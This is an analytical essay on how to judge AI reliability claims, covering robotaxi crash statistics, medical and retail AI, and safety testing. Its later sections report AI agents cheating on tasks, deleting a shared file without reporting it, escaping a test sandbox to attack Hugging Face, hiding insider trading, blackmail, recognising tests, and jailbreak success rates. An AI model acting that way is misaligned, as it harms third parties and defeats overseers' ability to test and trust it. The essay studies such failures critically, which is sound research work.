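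The choice of baseline matters even more. The bottom row compares all of Tesla's crashes with only the serious crashes of human drivers, which is not a valid comparison. The row above it probably has a subtler fault. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. Nationally, there are 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles, or one crash every 526,000 miles. The 500,000-mile estimate seems to count crashes rather than crashed vehicles. If so, it exaggerates Tesla's multiple by about 70%.

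Tesla's 14 crashes are also hard to compare with police records, because the federal reporting order has covered very minor incidents. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes of highly automated vehicles from mid-2021 to the end of 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have told the police about only 22% of them. If the same share held for Tesla, three of the 14 crashes would count, and its estimated crash rate in Austin would fall from 5 times the human rate to about the same as the human rate, with an interval from a fifth of that rate to three times it. But NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in June 2025, just before Tesla's first crashes, so more than 22% of Tesla's crashes were probably serious enough to report to the police. A fair comparison would most likely put Tesla's rate between 1 and 5 times the human rate.

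The monitors make the software look better than it was. If they prevented one crash for each one that happened, the software alone would have crashed every 29,000 miles. Tesla hasn't published how often they intervened, so outsiders can't correct for their effect. Outsiders also had little information about individual crashes, because at that time Tesla had the details withheld as confidential business information. Tesla first reported one July 2025 crash as "property damage only" and later amended the report to mention that someone had gone to hospital.

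### Tesla without monitors

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026. In July, its head of AI told investors that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). The word "notable" matters because Tesla's federal filing for mid-June to mid-July lists two crashes of driverless cars, according to EVWire. Both Teslas were stationary when human drivers hit them. Leaving such crashes out is reasonable when assessing blame, but the human baselines include crashes in which somebody else hit a stationary car, at least if it was waiting at a traffic light.

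Even 380,000 miles without a crash would have proved little. The website Live in the Future calculated that a human driver had a 35% chance of driving that far without one. That is correct for a driver who averages a crash every 360,000 miles, since the expected number of crashes is then 1.06 and e^(−1.06) is 0.35. With the baselines in the table, the chance ranges from 19% to 58%. By the rule of three, Tesla would have needed about 1.1 million miles without a crash to show that it was better than a driver who averages one every 360,000 miles.

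The fleet soon drove that far, but it had crashes along the way. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counted 24 driverless crashes in the federal data over nearly 2 million miles to the end of September, and 19 with monitors aboard since the service began. The driverless cars crashed once every 83,000 miles, nearly three times the rate Tesla gives for minor collisions by human drivers. That is somewhat better than the one crash every 57,000 miles of the first eight months, although chance could easily explain the improvement. Removing the monitors did not visibly make crashes more common, which counts in Tesla's favour, but Tesla chose when and where to remove them and presumably started where the software worked best.

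Motorhead reports that driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, but mileage rose faster. If the first nine crashes happened over roughly the 380,000 miles that Tesla reported in July, there was about one every 42,000 miles, compared with about one every 107,000 for the other 15. The dates don't match exactly, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that crashes per mile fell, contrary to the emphasis of the newsletter's headline.

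More importantly, the newsletter found that a remote operator was driving the car in five of the 43 crashes. In four of those, the car had first stopped or been unable to continue by itself. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. In two, it did not mark a remote operator in the relevant field of the form, so readers could learn this only from the written description. Motorhead found no crashes with a remote operator driving among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and another competitor, Zoox. Crash reports don't show how often remote operators drive, because they cover only crashes.

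On 22 October Tesla published its first safety report on the driverless service. DoNews, in a short Chinese news item it labels as AI-generated, says the report covers 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) with no injuries, no airbags deployed and no pedestrians or cyclists hit. Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over that distance. If those figures are right, the airbag result is encouraging, because a fleet expected to have four such crashes would have none only 2% of the time.

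The injury claim is weaker. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September report to NHTSA from Dallas, in which a robotaxi drove over a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger allegedly sought medical care. Tesla may not have counted this incident, because it compared itself with police data and the police may never have heard about the pothole. One injury would still be an excellent result if human drivers would have had nine, but nine is a high estimate. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in Austin had 1.42 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, the expected number is 4.4, and a fleet no safer than those drivers would have one or none about 7% of the time.

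A car can have a low rate of serious crashes and a high rate of minor ones. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi without pedals or a steering wheel, may be an example. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) says the eight crashes happened in its first two months of service. A Turkish report, Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, adds that four of them happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 km/h, and that both injury crashes happened in high-speed tests with a driver. Neither report gives the Cybercab's mileage, so its crash rate can't be calculated from them.

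Tesla's latest total, announced on 2 December, is 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, found it unclear whether this included miles with monitors or miles from testing before paid rides began. Dividing the number of driverless crashes by that total could therefore make the service look several times safer than it is.

Some failures don't cause a crash. In October NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the petitioner supplied three links to videos, and nobody had reported a related crash or injury. The allegation is unproven. If it is true, the cars have been putting children at risk, and that risk would not appear in crash statistics until a child was hurt.

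### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, a sister company of Google, has a much larger record and publishes the mileage, which no national rule requires. In early 2026 it reported more than 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. By the end of June it had driven 271.3 million. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers on surface streets in the same parts of the same cities:

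| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The 95% reduction is based on about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report, so one or two missing reports would change the figure a little. The numbers for injuries of any kind are much more certain because they are based on about 180 crashes, compared with more than 1,000 expected from the benchmark.

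Waymo's crash counts are harder to dispute than the human benchmark they are compared with. David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted in Fortune (2026), wrote that "we don’t yet know" whether a robotaxi trip is likelier to end in a crash than an equivalent one with a human driver. Waymo's benchmark may not be equivalent because it covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while a passenger might otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional. Waymo replies that nobody publishes suitable crash and mileage data for taxi drivers. Even if professionals had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo would still have 64% fewer than they do.

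Waymo estimates a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in San Francisco, while Teoh and colleagues estimate 1.27. Waymo adds crashes that people probably didn't report to the police, which raises the rate by nearly half, and gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars do most of their driving. Teoh and colleagues use unadjusted police records for the whole urban area and instead exclude trivial crashes from Waymo's count. Waymo's cars have 90% fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers by Waymo's method, and 76% fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method.

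The IIHS study is a valuable check, although it depends on Waymo's own mileage data and on three researchers' reading of often vague crash reports. The researchers found 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person might have reported, over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 68% below that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Some cities made up a far larger share of human drivers' mileage than of Waymo's, but weighting the cities by Waymo's mileage gives almost the same reduction, 67%.

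The difference was larger in Phoenix (76%) and Los Angeles (71%) than in San Francisco (35%). In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but this is based on just two crashes in little more than half a million miles. Waymo's cars drove into the back of another car in only two of the two-vehicle crashes, while other drivers ran into them in 13.

Injuries fell partly because many of the taxis were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that the taxi was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, and Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's taxis drove nearly half of their recent miles in California without a passenger. Empty taxis can't be the main cause, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set them off fell by the same 82%.

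Waymo's cars can also request information from remote employees when the software can't confidently interpret an unusual scene, but the car does the driving. The crash rate is a fair measure of the service because passengers always get both the software and the remote help. It doesn't show how many employees the service needs, which affects whether the taxis are cheaper to run than ordinary ones.

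Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too little to detect a difference. The fleet has nearly reached the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure assumes a fleet with no deaths. Rare accidents can also have consequences that a crash rate doesn't measure. In 2026 federal investigators opened a case after a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries, and single crashes led to the closure of driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise.

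Waymo's record is now strong evidence that a system once known mainly from demonstrations works better than the average driver on the streets and in the cities it covers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, qualified its finding with "on a limited scale". The evidence doesn't transfer to other companies. The researchers could not study Waymo's competitors in the same way because those companies published little or no mileage.

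### A sepsis alarm and a screening trial

Hospitals record what eventually happened to every patient, which in principle makes it easy to check a medical AI system against its developer's figures. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records in the United States, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test.

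For *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues applied a model developed by Epic to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how well it ranked patients by risk using the area under the curve, which is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

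At the alarm setting tested, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who had it. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model to their own patients before using it. That is a fair point about the alarm setting, but changing the setting doesn't affect how well the model ranks patients, so it can't explain the 0.63.

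Part of the explanation is that a model can score well by reacting to a doctor's orders, such as a blood test for infection, when the doctor already suspects sepsis. A later Michigan study, by Kamran and colleagues (2024), found that the model did little better than chance when the researchers used only the scores from before doctors had begun to act on a suspicion, which is when an alarm is most useful. In 2022 Epic released a revised model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data. The Michigan results are for the first version and don't establish how well the revised one works.

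AI in breast cancer screening has a better record. In Sweden, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

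Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. An earlier analysis had found that AI cut the number of readings by 44%. The most important measure was the number of cancers that women discovered between screenings, since these include the ones that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's goal of showing that AI did not make screening meaningfully worse.

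The trial assigned women to the two groups at random, which avoids the dispute over baselines that takes up much of the robotaxi debate. Both groups came from the same population, and the researchers counted cancers the same way in both. The trial is good evidence for the service the women received, but it tested one AI product in one country, always with at least one radiologist, so it is not evidence that AI can read mammograms alone.

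### Who checked the shopping

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops use cameras and shelf sensors to work out the bill, so customers can pick up what they want and leave. A correct receipt doesn't show a shopper whether the technology worked without human help. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, compared with an internal target of 50. More than 1,000 people in India reportedly did this work.

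Amazon disputed the account. It said that the reviewers mainly labelled shopping data to improve the system, as is common in machine learning, and that they checked only the small minority of purchases where the software could not determine what someone had bought. It did not publish its own figure to replace the 700.

The two accounts may partly describe different work. Someone who labels a video a week after the sale is training the next version of the software, while someone who decides whether the customer took one yoghurt or two before Amazon charges the card is helping to run the shop. Both could appear in a count of reviewed sales, but only the second is an intervention. The distinction matters to a retailer thinking of buying the system because, if each check takes three minutes, 700 checks per 1,000 sales take 35 hours and 50 checks take two and a half.

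Correct receipts don't show how often Amazon's checkout technology relied on human reviewers, because good reviewers would also make the receipts correct. Amazon could settle the dispute by publishing the share of sales that needed a person before the charge went through. The company removed the technology from its larger Fresh supermarkets in the United States in 2024 but continued to sell it to other shops, such as those in stadiums and airports. This suggests the technology suited small shops better than weekly supermarket shopping, but a change of business strategy is weak evidence of how often the cameras failed.

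### What operators and users report

Most AI products have no crash reports or hospital records, so researchers have to ask the people involved. *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan and colleagues, combines a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 detailed case studies. About 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to judge the agent's work. Most teams used existing models with carefully written instructions rather than training their own.

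Short runs limit how much small error rates can compound, because a person who checks the work every ten steps can correct an error before the agent builds on it. The resulting service may be dependable, but its reliability depends partly on the checker, and a buyer who removes the checks to save money should expect less reliable results.

The survey covers agents that teams decided to keep and has little information about projects they abandoned. The practitioners chose to take part and had some reason to present their work as a success. The study dates from 2025, so teams using the much stronger models of late 2026 may well allow longer runs.

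Users mention the same problem as operators. Anthropic's *What 81,000 People Want from AI* (2026) reports on interviews that a version of its model Claude conducted with more than 80,000 Claude users in 159 countries. About a quarter of them raised unreliability, the most common concern, ahead of jobs and people's loss of control over their own lives.

That doesn't mean Claude is wrong a quarter of the time, or that a quarter of its users get bad answers. Somebody who uses AI all day may meet an error every afternoon and still find it very useful, and somebody who asks for one recipe a week may never notice a mistake. People who had given up on AI because it failed them were unlikely to be in the sample, as were people who use only other companies' products. Some respondents may also have been politer or blunter about Claude than they would have been with a human interviewer from another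 organisation.

People also misjudge results they have seen themselves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* describes a trial in which METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks by 16 experienced developers. The developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer when allowed to use it. Today's tools are far better, so the slowdown no longer applies. The misjudgment is still a reason to be cautious about surveys, because these developers were experts judging their own work and they got the direction of the effect wrong.

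## Demonstrations and tests of safety

Customers soon notice if a booking agent gets one trip in four wrong. They are much less likely to learn of a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, even a serious one, such as sending a customer's passport details to a stranger. Developers therefore test new models for harmful behaviour before release, and often publish the results as part of the launch.

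A company has to find a system's best attempt to make it look capable, but it can show almost any attempt to make it look safe, because nearly all of them show no safety problems. The danger to users comes from the worst of a very large number of attempts, and a demonstration is unlikely to include one of these.

Suppose a model fails in a seriously harmful way once in 100,000 uses, and its developer tests it 1,000 times. The chance that none of the tests produces a failure is (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, which would allow up to 30,000 failures a day. The developer would need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

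As with capability, choosing among results makes a good safety record less informative. If a developer runs 100 tests on each of ten versions that all fail 1% of the time and publishes the best result, there is a 99% chance that it will show no failures. The developer may be acting in good faith, since releasing the version with the best safety record seems responsible.

How much a failure rate matters also depends on how much harm each failure could do. A hundred rude replies a day would be far less serious than a hundred sets of working instructions for a poison, which could be a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason.

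### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A developer can learn more from 1,000 tests by measuring how close each one came to a failure. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the share of answers that show the harmful behaviour. If that probability is one in 10,000, a tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal.

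Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger number of requests will include worse ones. Let p be the highest elicitation probability among n requests. Extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records, suggests that the logarithm of 1/p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example it shrinks by a third:

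| Requests | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In practice, Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when people send n requests once each, which is

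1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance that an AI system gives at least one harmful answer can be high even if the risk from each request is tiny. If it receives 100,000 requests, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63%.

To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all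 the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a developer think a system is safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many full answers to each request and checked each one for a key piece of information. Forecasts of whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time were right in 75% of cases. The researchers also forecast how often a model answering multiple-choice questions would choose to gain power or avoid being switched off, though its answers may differ from what it does as an agent.

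The method assumes that people will send the same kinds of requests after the launch as the developer tested before it, but attackers adapt and ordinary users find new uses for a model. The researchers checked its forecasts only up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, while popular models handle billions of requests. It also can't forecast a kind of harm that nobody thought to test for.

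### How developers report safety results

Developers usually publish safety results in a system card, a report on a new model's tests and risks, often as comparisons. For example, OpenAI wrote in a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, that the model responds more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to challenging requests taken from real use. Customers can learn from such a comparison that the newer model is safer, but not how often it responds unsafely.

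OpenAI's launch page gave rates for one new test, which gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the company built the test after a July incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

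Luck can't explain a difference that large unless the test was tiny. The 0% is harder to interpret without the number of runs, because 100 clean runs would still be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%. OpenAI also already knew about this failure and had strong reasons to fix it, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

Some safety tests make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use. In its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI said it had built one set of tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

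The number of attempts matters most when somebody is trying to make a safeguard fail. The safeguard has to hold on every attempt, so its reliability is a form of pass^k, and the attacker's chance of getting past it at least once is pass@k. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives some results per attempt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts got past the safeguards against chemical weapons and 2.9% got past those against biological weapons. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, someone who made 50 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

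Real attempts are far from independent. Gray Swan runs public contests that pay people to look for weaknesses in models, so that it can test for them. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, but only 26% of the participants ever succeeded. Success must have depended heavily on who was trying, how long they kept at it and which model they faced, so neither the 2.8% nor the 26% describes the risk from a skilled and persistent attacker.

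News reports can easily confuse the success rate per attempt with the share of attacks that succeed within several attempts. Faisal writes that attacks on one Nvidia model succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which probably means 94.3% of the attacks succeeded within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce that figure.

### When a model recognises a test

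Test results predict a model's behaviour in use only if it behaves the same way when tested. Some models now write, while working through a safety test, that the situation looks like a test. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research, an outside safety lab, found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Its earlier figures were 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no steady trend. OpenAI's November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was in a test.

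Apollo concluded that GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment or misalignment, as quoted by Transformer, a news site that covers AI. A rough calculation shows when a model's ability to recognise tests is a serious problem. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of all tests, but never in those it recognises. If it recognises 41.1% of the tests, it misbehaves in 1.7% of the rest, which is a modest correction. But if it recognises 95% of them and seldom mentions it, it misbehaves in 20% of the rest.

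Multiplying a failure rate of zero still gives zero, so correcting a perfect score means excluding the tests the model recognised. If a model passed all 1,000 tests but recognised 411 of them as tests, only 589 are informative, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If it recognised 950, the limit is 6%. Even these limits may be too low, because a model may find the most alarming scenarios easiest to recognise, and those matter most.

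Recognizing a test can also make a model look less safe than it is, because the model may treat the scenario as a game and do something it would not do to a real person.

Counting a model's written remarks about being tested is an unreliable way to measure how often it recognises tests, because the count also falls if the model writes less about them. OpenAI states in the GPT-6 Astra system card that the model's monitorability, meaning how well an observer can detect misbehaviour, is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Forkast reports that monitorability improved when observers looked only at the model's actions.

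Records from real use avoid part of this problem. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. If the company published the number of problems the monitor finds and the number of uses it covers, outsiders could compare the rate with the test results. The monitor will miss some failures, so the true rate would be higher than the recorded one.

### How often agents cheat

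Gray Swan's tracker is useful partly because the company tests many developers' models in the same way. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that makes a job look finished without doing it properly, or breaks a limit to finish it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which an agent cheated in each of 25 scenarios, then averages the 25 shares. These are some of the results for 20 models:

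| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and the bottom of the table is much too large to be luck, and a buyer could reasonably act on it. Small differences may be luck. Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times and that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. An agent that cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%.

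The figures are for Gray Swan's scenarios, so GPT-6.2 Astra may cheat on more or less than 0.8% of the jobs people give it. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train their models on them, but this makes it hard for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble ordinary work. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

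A model that does well on one safety test may do badly on another. Google's newest models cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they were among the best at resisting hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

Cheating rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers use different denominators. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists two earlier audits of a cybersecurity test. One found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and the other found it in 3.4% of successful runs. In a new audit of 22 models, 37.1% of successful runs under standard instructions involved cheating. This inflated the models' capability scores: they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Successful cheating therefore happened in 15.4% of all runs, a figure that is more comparable to the 0.3% and still far higher.

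### Demonstrations of danger

Researchers and campaigners also publish striking examples of AI models behaving badly, and these need the same scrutiny as a company's launch film. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, under the title *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. According to the site, nobody has verified the reports. An AI model rated 121 of them (3.4%) as severe and 1,468 (40.7%) as negligible. The collection is useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but it can't show how often they do, because it doesn't include the total number of agent runs.

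Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute made a broader criticism of studies of scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The ape researchers noted down such feats without working out how often they would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting him, and funding for the field collapsed.

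Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in research on scheming, including reliance on anecdotes. In a well-known story, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, by pretending to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. Unseen human help can make a launch film misleading in the same way.

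Another weakness is the lack of a proper comparison. In one study, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might hide their abilities from testers, but it could equally show that models follow instructions. In other studies, a model is given conflicting goals and sometimes pursues the one that sounds sinister, such as avoiding shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and then that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent in that case, the shutdown result is weak evidence of a wish to survive.

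Summerfield and colleagues also object to wording that goes beyond the evidence. One study reported that models often "know" when they are being evaluated, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. The researchers compare this to claiming that a program that can sort indoor photographs from outdoor ones knows whether its own computer is indoors. The objection applies less to Apollo's figures, which come from what models write during the tests.

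Definitions can inflate a count of dangerous behaviour just as they can inflate a success rate. Palisade Research, a non-profit, had models play chess against a program far too strong for them and reported how often they cheated. Summerfield and colleagues accepted the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the definition of cheating also covered unexpected moves, which may have been bad chess. In a revised version of the study, the cheating rate was 88% of runs for o3 and 36% of 123 runs for an older model, o1-preview, according to *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026). The finding for o3 has therefore held up, though it applies only to games that o3 could not win honestly.

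Some newer studies have the controls that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. After seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no earlier work. The set-up alone therefore produced a cheating rate of 32%, and the teammate's example accounts for only the 38-point increase.

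### What one striking example can establish

Researchers who publish a single alarming example often defend it as an existence proof. In one experiment, a model managing a share portfolio under pressure traded on inside information, then hid this from its manager. The researchers treated the example as proof that such behaviour could happen, and wrote that they drew no conclusions about how likely it was in practice.

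The defence is logically sound, for the same reason that a launch film chosen from many takes can prove a task possible. Proof that something can happen is also more useful for safety than for capability. A customer gains little from an agent that makes the right booking once in 100,000 attempts, but a harmful act that happens once in 100,000 uses may happen every day. If testers see one failure in 1,000 representative tests, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%. With 10 million uses a day, that would be between 250 and 56,000 failures a day, and a developer would want to know about the problem even at the low end.

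A demonstration that a model can behave a certain way fails if people supplied the behaviour themselves. Telling a model to deceive shows only that it can deceive on request. Artificial scenarios are harder to judge. In one study, a model blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair, and Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers had ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result doesn't show how common blackmail would be in an ordinary office. But if a model is used 10 million times a day, a situation that arises once in 100,000 uses would arise 100 times a day, so a developer can't dismiss a scenario just because it is unusual.

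Readers often overlook the difference between what is possible and what is likely, even when researchers state it clearly. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a research note by Apollo about models recognising when they are being tested. The note began with a warning that its analysis was less rigorous than a published paper's, but others still cited it widely.

The attack on Hugging Face is stronger evidence than a laboratory scenario in one respect, because the agents harmed a real company that had not agreed to be part of a test. It shows that agents can break out of a test and do damage. Estimating how often this happens would also require OpenAI to publish how many similar tests it ran in which the agents did not break out.

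## What courts and regulators require of a demonstration

A company usually decides how much to publish about the making of a demonstration. But if a regulator investigates or a customer sues, the company may have to hand over internal records, and its employees may have to testify. US law on staged demonstrations, including the leading case, which concerned shaving cream, is much older than today's AI products.

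### The sandpaper test

Colgate-Palmolive made three television commercials to prove that its Rapid Shave cream could soften sandpaper. In them, someone spread the cream on what looked like sandpaper and immediately shaved it clean with a razor. The surface was plexiglass covered with sand. Real sandpaper of that type had to soak for about 80 minutes before it could be shaved, and on the television of the time it would have looked like plain coloured paper.

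The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices, ordered Colgate and its advertising agency to stop passing off props as proof of what a product can do. An appeals court objected that a prop doesn't harm viewers if the picture accurately shows what the product can do, but the US Supreme Court sided with the FTC.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co.* (1965), Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for the Court that even if the shaving cream worked and Colgate had tested it, making viewers think they had seen the test was deceptive. Colgate argued that buyers care only whether a product performs as shown. Warren answered that a seller may not invent a testimonial even for a good product. With either a fake test or a fake testimonial, the seller tells people they can rely on something other than its own word.

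The Court allowed advertisers to film actors happily eating "ice cream" that was really mashed potato, because that scene isn't offered as proof of anything. They couldn't use the potato if the commercial invited viewers to judge the ice cream's rich texture for themselves. Advertisers could simulate a test if they made clear that it was a simulation.

In the film of the booking agent, an employee who secretly types in the card details serves the same purpose as the plexiglass. If the company presents the film as proof that the agent can pay, the Court's reasoning suggests that the film is deceptive even if the agent can pay by itself at other times. A caption such as "an employee completes the payment" would remove the problem. The ruling is harder to apply when a company chooses which attempt to show. If the film shows a booking that succeeded on the twentieth attempt, it uses no prop,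 and viewers see what really happened.

### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's "reasonable basis" rule fits the selected booking better. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed that advertisers need such a basis for any objective claim before they publish it, including a claim that an advertisement only implies, if reasonable people would understand it that way. If viewers would reasonably conclude from the film that the agent usually gets bookings right, the company needs evidence for that claim, and one success in 20 attempts is evidence against it.

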